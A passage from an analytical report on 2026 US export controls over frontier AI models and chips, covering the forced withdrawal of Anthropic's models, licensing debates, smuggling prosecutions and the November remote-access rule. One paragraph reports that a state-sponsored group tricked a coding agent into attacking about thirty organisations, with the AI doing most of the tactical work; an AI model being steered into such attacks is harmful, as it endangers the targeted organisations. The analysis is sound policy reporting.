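Lutnick cited two powers in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using the second power to restrict every foreigner in every country. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The restrictions were lifted by July, so the court may never rule on that question.

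The strength of the government's position depends on what exactly it was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the safeguards.
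- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, and blocking all use only if the model's safeguards didn't work.
- **Any use of the model.** This is the broadest reading and the closest to what Anthropic said it had been told. It is also the hardest to square with BIS's earlier advice.

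Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, thought the government's legal framework was plausible but the facts were unclear. On the second reading, a worldwide ban would be lawful only if the safeguards were seriously deficient, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they were.

The third reading would affect many companies besides Anthropic. If using a model remotely is an export, a company that sells an AI service to foreign customers, or lets foreign employees maintain it, might need to check whether each customer or employee requires a licence. Mayer Brown suggested BIS could instead publish technical criteria, so that all developers would know which model abilities concern the agency.

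### The case for acting quickly

The best argument for the letter is that some harm from a model can't be undone. If a foreign intelligence service uses a model to find a hundred unknown software flaws, it keeps that knowledge after the developer closes its account. BIS gave a similar reason for rushing out its 2022 chip rule, and an is-informed letter is even faster because it takes effect when the company receives it.

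Hostile states have already misused American models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI system did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports*, Semafor later reported that officials had also feared a China-linked group was getting access to Mythos. The Executive Brief treats the claim as unconfirmed.

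David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, said the administration sent the letter only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If so, removing Fable would have done little to stop attackers, who could switch to another model. CEPA, a Washington think tank, agreed in a commentary that officials had overstated the added risk.

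The choice of Anthropic as the target also raised suspicions. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Adam Thierer, of the libertarian think tank R Street, thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against this explanation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. But OpenAI was sent a request and still had a limited launch, while the order to Anthropic removed a product already on sale.

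It was reasonable to want a fast way to stop a dangerous release. Commerce's use of the power is harder to defend, because an order aimed at foreign spies took the models away from American defenders for two weeks, and from some of the people who could have strengthened the safeguards. Lutnick's first exemptions restored access for both groups, which suggests that on 12 June officials had not fully considered the order's effects. They might have achieved much of their purpose by pausing only new accounts or the models' hacking-related functions, if Anthropic could have done that reliably.

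### Does this amount to licensing?

Commentators with very different politics concluded that the United States now had, in effect, a licensing system for frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day OpenAI limited its launch. Conner developed the argument for the Center for American Progress in August. He argued that the government had come to set the standards models must meet, help decide who gets them early, and control when the public can have them, although no single step had created a licensing system.

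Under the voluntary framework, developers may legally refuse to share a model, but they have seen the government take Anthropic's best product off the market. Conner argues that this made the export controls an implicit threat behind every later request. Washington bargained with Nvidia over the H20 in a similar way.

OpenAI's conduct is only moderate evidence for the theory, because the company had other reasons to cooperate. It was already pressing for mandatory evaluations of advanced models, and developers had limited access to models with strong hacking abilities before any official asked them to. A 12-day delay was also a small concession for good relations with the government. A better test would be whether a developer faced consequences for releasing a covered model over officials' objections. If it faced none, the framework would look voluntary.

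Under a formal licensing system, such as the one for chips, applicants know the performance limits, the documents they have to supply and the office that will decide. The administration reportedly finished its framework for models in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes broad government power over AI but considered this informal arrangement worse than formal licensing, because companies would find its decisions almost impossible to dispute.

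Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a developer can appeal. Secrecy about the questions is easy to justify. A public list of the exact hacking tasks that worry the National Security Agency would help attackers, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits for chips.

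### Who gains from discretion

Heath criticises more than the missing rules. He sees the executive order as part of what he calls the "Chokepoint State", borrowing from Farrell and Newman, who were mainly interested in power over foreigners. Heath argues that the Trump administration has increasingly organised its power at home in the same way, controlling access to money, goods and information so that it can reward allies and punish opponents.

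In his view this suits large developers. They help write the framework and choose the trusted partners, and the government's approval makes them look responsible. A smaller company has no such role and can't point to a published standard it has met. Kristian Stout praised the order for rejecting mandatory licences, but he also warned that it could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

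The events of June support only part of this. Anthropic was one of the largest developers and still suffered the most. Being an insider seems to depend on a company's standing with the White House as well as its size. That standing can change, and companies can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an official's opinion of them. By the end of June many technology companies were alarmed rather than pleased. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some longed for the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured.

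Discretion could also distort politics. Conner imagines a president who gives one party early access to the best models before an election and denies it to the other, without having to tell anyone. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that probably nobody outside the government and the developer would find out.

The two sides in the Anthropic dispute were closer than their quarrel suggests on the principle that the government should be able to restrict models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against political favouritism. Conner likewise wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), an article for the NYU Stern Center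 for Business and Human Rights, praised the classified benchmark as a good foundation and criticised the order only for not making testing compulsory. By August members of Congress had introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a licensing law would be more useful domestically than as an export control, since export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Two weeks after Fable returned, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which can't be withdrawn. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so controls on those models could deny rivals stronger hacking capabilities for a while. That delay is useful if defenders use it to repair their systems, so cutting off their access in June was a very harmful side effect.

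Even if courts reject the theory behind the June letter, the government could still put pressure on developers through its purchasing power. As a September commentary in Lawfare pointed out, it could make the "voluntary" framework a condition of selling to federal agencies, without a licensing law. The appeals court's decision on Claude strengthens that option, because a developer that falls out with the Pentagon now also risks losing the Pentagon's contractors as customers for defence work. The pressure is greatest on companies that depend on federal customers, and it would do little to restrain a developer that sells mainly to consumers or publishes its models for anyone to download.

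## Autumn 2026: smuggled chips, remote access and the November rule

Anthropic was able to take its models off the market within hours of the June letter because it runs them on servers it controls. Nvidia doesn't have that control over the chips it sells. Many go to server makers, which sell the servers to data centres and dealers around the world. By the time a chip is in use, Nvidia may not know who owns it, and the owner may not know who is really using it.

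### Ways around the controls

The simplest method is resale. A buyer in a country where the chips need no licence orders servers, tells the seller that they will stay there, and ships them to China. Prosecutors in Singapore have brought a case over such false statements. By July 2026 they had charged four people and four companies over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). In November they charged a fifth person, the director of a Singapore firm, with 41 offences, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) put the number of servers at 917. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. The charges listed in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) are mainly for fraud and money laundering, so they rest on Singapore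 law, not US export rules.

A front company makes resale harder to detect. Sellers check the company that places the order, so a buyer who would fail the check can have someone else order for it. US prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company, of using his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, according to CNA's *Chinese national faces charges in US over illegal Nvidia chip shipments* (2026).

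Renting chips, unlike smuggling them, required no deception, because BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 left computing power supplied through the cloud outside the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre without Chinese owners could therefore buy H100s openly and rent them to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent.

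Smuggling causes a greater loss of control than rental, because nobody outside China can take back a smuggled chip, while a data centre can end a rental contract. But a rented H100 trains a model as well as a smuggled one, and the law did not limit how many a Chinese company could rent. Rental may therefore have done more than smuggling to narrow the American lead.

### What is known about Megaspeed

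Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). The company's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) links it financially to Alibaba through units in Singapore and Malaysia.

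None of this was necessarily illegal. Whether Megaspeed broke US law depends mainly on whether any of its chips physically went to China and on who ultimately owned it, because a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence for such chips anywhere.

An indictment announced by the US Justice Department on 8 December 2026 addresses the second point. It alleges that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China, and that his company is affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that two other defendants had worked at Super Micro, a Californian server maker that one of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded. Prosecutors say the three men conspired to divert servers worth more than $2.5 billion.

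Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two are fugitives. A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October. His plea is the strongest evidence so far of a smuggling scheme, but it doesn't establish what Megaspeed did. Prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its checks.

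The American suppliers stopped dealing with Megaspeed well before the government told them to. US authorities began investigating in 2024. Super Micro says it cut Megaspeed off in February 2025, and Nvidia did so that June. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in late November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had acted (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). This supports the idea that willing companies can act faster than the law, because they can refuse a customer on suspicion while officials usually need a case they can defend. However, Nvidia took at least five months to act after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, learned of the investigation.

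### Huang's testimony

BIS relies heavily on what Nvidia knows about its customers, including Megaspeed, which was spending billions on Nvidia's chips.

The White House then helped him return. President Trump called him twice while he was out of office, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Trump has acknowledged that he was partly worried about a falling stock market. A government that depends on a company for its lead in AI and for a healthy stock market may find it hard to treat that company as a suspect.

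Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's advanced chips into China. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted anything, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

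He also explained why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Servers often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and when Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's, it "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". But he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

Huang's admission and his denial could both be true, because the export rules depend on what a seller knew. Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller can't avoid it by ignoring warning signs. So the dispute is largely about what Nvidia had heard about Megaspeed, and when. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that the Commerce Department sent the company, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The day before the hearing, Nvidia's general counsel gave testimony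 that AP described as contradicting Huang's. Nvidia delayed its quarterly report the same week, saying it was examining possible export violations, so Huang vouched for the company's compliance before it had finished checking.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senators also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

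### What the November rule requires

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. The administration had been working on such a rule for some time, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that companies might see a version as early as September. The scandal therefore probably affected when the rule came out more than the decision to write one.

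The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau's wording suggests that the Commerce Department had lost control of the policy or wanted some distance from it.

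The rule took effect on 19 November. Its main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the parties know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power (more than 12 million TPP) to certain companies. These companies are headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, or have an ultimate parent that is.

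The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out in this way. It didn't declare the rental itself an export, which would have contradicted its 2009 advice. The approach is harder to apply to a data centre that already has its chips and later takes on Chinese customers. Nothing crosses a border in that case, but BIS treats the change of use as requiring a licence, and the duty can fall on the data centre's owner or operator. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

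Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". They would keep their chips but might not be able to buy more. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants to grow, but less so to one that is content to rent out its existing chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, which could worry operators that had relied on BIS's old advice.

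BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it still applies to shipping the best chips, such as Blackwells, to China. On paper, a Chinese company now has a better chance of renting Blackwells in Malaysia than of importing them. It could also buy H200s, if Beijing let it. If the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 were all H200s, their total TPP would be more than a thousand times the new limit.

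The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres and a chip that stays in the United States is never exported. The House's Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting BIS control remote access directly. It would also make the rule easier to defend in court if a data centre challenged the provision on changes of use.

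A less prominent part of the rule requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. Without these restrictions, a restricted company could have its own advanced chips made abroad instead of buying Nvidia's.

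### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit in chips is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Newer chips reach it sooner. The table uses Nvidia's figures for the B200. For Nvidia's best chip of 2025, it uses the ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated.

| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 or H800 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
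| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| Nvidia's best chip of 2025 | about 56,000 | about 214 |

Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 Blackwell chips each. Three racks of its best 2025 chips would be just over the limit, and a large data centre has hundreds of racks. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with about 100,000 chips, is a reasonable example of a cluster that could train a frontier model today. With the best 2025 chips, it would total 5.6 billion TPP, about 470 times the limit.

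A developer restricted to 760 H100s couldn't train anything close to a frontier model. Even at their full 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model. But they could still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, including its final tuning, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. On 760 of those chips it would take

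2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. The same number of H100s could hold about twenty copies of an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3, though fewer once they also had to answer questions. A Chinese company could therefore serve some overseas customers from a site below the limit, but not millions of them.

The figure therefore seems well chosen to block frontier training, at least at one site. A customer might try to get around it by renting a little from many data centres. BIS partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might rent 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites in Malaysia. The operator needs a licence if the sites are linked, because the total is 14.2 million TPP, but not if they are counted separately,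 at 4.7 million each.

This distinction makes sense for training. The chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, so a customer who split the work across several sites would have to connect them, and they should then count as one. Running a finished model is different, because each site can answer its own users without contacting the others. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres and use all 7,000 to serve customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate Chinese customers' computing from the rest, so some will probably reorganise their sites around the definition, much as Nvidia designed chips around the earlier limits.

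### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't cover "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Without the exception, the rule could have disrupted TikTok and many shopping sites outside China, with little benefit to security.

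The exception for recommender systems is hard to enforce because they can run on the same chips as language models. ByteDance operates one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops advanced AI models. If it rents 5,000 chips for recommendations, the data centre's operator needs a way to tell that it isn't using them to train a language model at night, when fewer people are watching videos. The operator might notice from the traffic between chips or the way they use memory, but customers could partly disguise these patterns, and many won't want to be watched so closely. The exception would be safer if it covered only chips that the customer reserved for recommendations and let the operator monitor.

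### Who checks the customers

Enforcement falls first on the companies. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The November rule restricts the rental itself and covers both foreign and American operators, unlike the customer-identification rule proposed in January 2024.

These checks are hard to do well. A shell company in Singapore can have a director in Hong Kong and an owner in the British Virgin Islands, and the real customer may appear on none of the documents. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the people evading the checks included insiders who knew how the checks worked. BIS can inspect only a few sites itself. The rule still gives operators a reason to be careful, because a data centre that loses access to new American chips may lose its business. But the operators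 most willing to take the risk are probably small companies with few other customers.

The United States also expects other governments to help. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse standing in the export-control system. A government could reasonably reply that it has no duty to enforce another country's law, particularly on rentals that the United States allowed until November.

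### Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, now part of the House's defence bill, would rely less on paperwork. The version introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that, before export, controlled chips have a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

The usual proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal:

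1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. No one can fake a quick reply from a distant chip without copying its key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because network congestion can also cause a delay.

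This method would have helped with the kind of resale that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, if someone had checked regularly. It would have worked less well on Megaspeed's boxes, because an unplugged chip can't respond. A buyer could say for months that its servers were still in storage, so officials would need a rule for chips that don't respond, such as an inspection if a chip hasn't reported within 60 days of delivery.

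Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese developer rented an H100 in Malaysia, the chip would pass every location check. The Chip Security Act and the November rule therefore deal with separate problems.

Flynn's trade association objected that foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its position. But the proposal needs only the chip's rough distance from a server, not the customer's data or a way to switch the chip off. That seems a modest requirement when the government already licenses each shipment, though buyers would have to trust that the mechanism did nothing more.

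### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, so Microsoft can order chips for a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor without the licence that a local competitor needs. The exemption depends on reports. Morrison Foerster says the exporter has to file them, and Stan describes them as monthly. The exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries, so Microsoft's data centre would still be subject to the limit on computing power for Chinese customers.

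The best reason for the exemption is that American companies are easier to punish than, say, a shell company in Singapore, which can disappear. US courts can reach their executives, bank accounts and largest customers, and a company such as Microsoft has far more to lose from a violation than it could gain from one Chinese customer. The exemption also spares BIS from reviewing many applications from well-known companies and gives officials a regular record of where the chips go. It supports the policy, already visible in the Gulf deals, of having American companies run the data centres that other countries host.

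But a company's nationality is only a rough guide to whether it will keep chips away from China. The alleged scheme at Super Micro, a Californian company, involved one of its co-founders. Amazon and Oracle have both legally rented computing power to ByteDance. The exemption also leaves out companies from close allies, so a Japanese or French cloud company that wants to build in Thailand needs a licence even if its security is better than an American competitor's. Allied companies could qualify for the Diffusion Rule's best terms, but that rule also required audits and guards, whereas the new exemption requires reports.

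A fairer exemption would be open to any company that accepted the same reporting and allowed inspections, as was BIS's 2024 programme for approving foreign data centres in advance. American companies might still qualify more easily, but they would do so because of what they agreed to do. The rule now gives them a commercial advantage that isn't needed for its stated purpose. Foreign governments will find it hard to tell how much of the policy is about security and how much is about selling American cloud services.

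### Singapore and Malaysia

Within hours of the announcement, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with US authorities how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They didn't criticise the rule directly. They said Singapore doesn't condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws, including export controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said the investigation into Megaspeed would continue.

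Garekar says the rule creates a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Garekar also warns that it could end the region's data-centre boom. That may overstate the danger, because the American companies can keep building and the rule allows licences for everyone else. Operators that depended on Chinese tenants will suffer most. Every data centre in Singapore will also have to find out who really owns its customers, which large companies can more easily afford.

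Relations between American and Singaporean investigators were already strained. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests, especially about Super Micro. This weakens the American threat to punish governments that tolerate evasion, because Singapore was already prosecuting people over suspect servers before the rule and needed evidence from an American company to do so.

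Malaysia has been stepping up its own investigation into Nvidia chips. In July 2025, its trade ministry began to require a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. A permit can help catch smugglers, but it has no effect on a data centre in Johor that rents its chips to a company in Shanghai. To stop such rentals, Malaysia would have to turn away business that its own law allows, while American competitors next door could still import chips without a licence.

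## How other states have responded to dependence on US firms

A data centre in Johor is subject to Malaysian law whoever runs it. If Microsoft runs it, the US government also has authority over it, because Washington can give American companies orders about what they do abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much of the world's computing power is subject to both a host country's law and US authority in this way.

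One study searched 193 countries for "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, mostly by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any. After the sources were checked by hand, the study counted 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals.

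American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11% of the total value, and those operated by Chinese companies, mostly inside China, made up 5%. The remaining 36% was in projects with no known operator, perhaps because many were still being planned. Excluding those projects, the American share would be 75%.

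### What legal reach means

A government can claim authority over a data centre on its own territory. It can also claim authority over its citizens and companies wherever they are, which lawyers call the nationality principle. An American-run data centre in the Netherlands is therefore subject to claims by both the Dutch and US governments. Richardson and colleagues call the operator a "jurisdictional hook", but they stress that a claim isn't the same as control. The US government's control also depends on its power to enforce an order, the company's willingness to cooperate and any agreement with the host government.

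They combined their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the other 46%, the US government could have some legal claim over

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

of the total. The same sum gives 80% for AI data centres.

These figures are rough because investment is an imperfect measure of computing power and Synergy's estimate covers only the very large data centres of the biggest cloud and internet companies. The operators also include Equinix, which mostly rents space and electricity to customers who bring their own servers. The US government could order Equinix to lock a customer out, but Equinix would have little ability to read that customer's data.

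Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act requires a company subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data is stored abroad. Complying can put the company in conflict with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities.

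According to Lawfare, Europeans used to worry mainly about American access to data, but they now also have a deeper fear of technological dependence. The CLOUD Act doesn't let the US government switch off a foreign customer's service. It would use sanctions or export controls to do that.

### More projects, mostly with American parts

Governments have responded mainly by building their own AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, launched in April 2026, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The first edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's creators on the blog consensusdrift. The August update, which covers projects up to June, lists 184 in 67 countries.

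About 59% of the projects provide infrastructure such as data centres, and 32% develop or adapt models. The money is much more concentrated than the projects, with the UAE and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment. The totals combine money already spent with money that governments have only announced.

More than three-fifths of the sovereign AI infrastructure and model projects covered in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April, but these projects may still use American chips.

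A state can train its own AI model and still depend on US chips, as South Korea did with A.X K1. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the model from scratch with government support and published its weights, so nobody can take it away from Korea. The training took 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, and Korea will probably need more American chips to train a much better model.

### The prosecutor's email

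Two incidents made dependence on US firms a political issue among American allies. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, then lost his Microsoft email account.

Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account, forcing him to move to the Swiss provider Proton Mail (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself.

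In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) hearing that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in his evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a report by The Register summarised in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

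The first two versions of events are compatible, because the court could keep its service while its prosecutor lost his. The correction weakens Microsoft's claim that the court made the decision. Who closed the email account may not matter much to other governments, because either way a British lawyer working in the Netherlands lost his email and his British bank accounts as a result of an American sanction.

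A company can also cut off a state without an order from Washington. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry after its review supported parts of a newspaper investigation (Microsoft, 2025). Many people who worried about Khan's email may have welcomed that decision, but it was also possible because a state depended on a US firm.

### Allied reactions to the June 2026 withdrawal

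The second incident came in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two best models after the US government required licences for foreign users. According to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), this was the first time Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that week. President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models was suddenly cut off, Newsday reported. Woodward and Rogoyski describe his warning as a matter of security, since European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

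But Macron also wanted the models. He forcefully urged the United States not to keep advanced AI to itself, and discussed with G7 leaders and company executives how "trusted partners" might get access (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory, saying it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)).

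At home, French ministers presented the withdrawal as a reason to become more independent. The government said it would end a contract with Palantir, the American data-analysis company, and invest more than €650 million extra in AI (Jucan, 2026, *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI*). But the journalist Isabelle Szczepanski argued in *Fable 5* (2026) that Europe had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacked the technological results to free itself from decisions made elsewhere.

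Governments launched more AI projects in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2024, most of them before 12 June, so the withdrawal didn't start the rush to build. It may have changed what governments wanted from those projects, because a national data centre is of limited help if the model it uses runs on a server in the United States.

### Promises of access

The easiest response is to ask the supplier for a guarantee. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to stop its cloud operations in Europe, Fortune reported. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft had also made contractual commitments to support its customers.

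Such promises are useful only if the company has time to fight. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of the June letter, and access returned in less than three weeks. When the company sued the Pentagon earlier in the year, one court suspended the blacklisting after 17 days, and another refused to. A lawsuit that took that long would have been little help to a hospital that had lost access to its model.

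Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary contracts and continuity plans deal with a supplier's failures, but the law required this withdrawal, so the supplier couldn't fix it. They recommend asking suppliers for notice and help with switching, but they put more weight on agreements between governments. The US government could publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand and exempt their essential users. Allies have something to offer in return, such as the Netherlands' control over ASML's chipmaking machines.

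Breaking an agreement with an ally would hurt Washington more than a broken customer contract would, so an agreement would be a better guarantee, though still not a very safe one. A president who believes that a model is helping hostile hackers may decide to break the agreement despite the diplomatic damage. The repeated changes to the rules on Nvidia's H20 chip would also make allies cautious about relying on a promise from one administration.

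### American clouds on local soil

American companies also sell "sovereign" clouds, which keep a customer's data in the customer's country and often limit who can see it. In Abu Dhabi, Oracle operates more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips as part of the government's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud project. In Europe, Microsoft has created a new governance structure to scrutinize its services more closely, and Milward offered to extend it to Britain.

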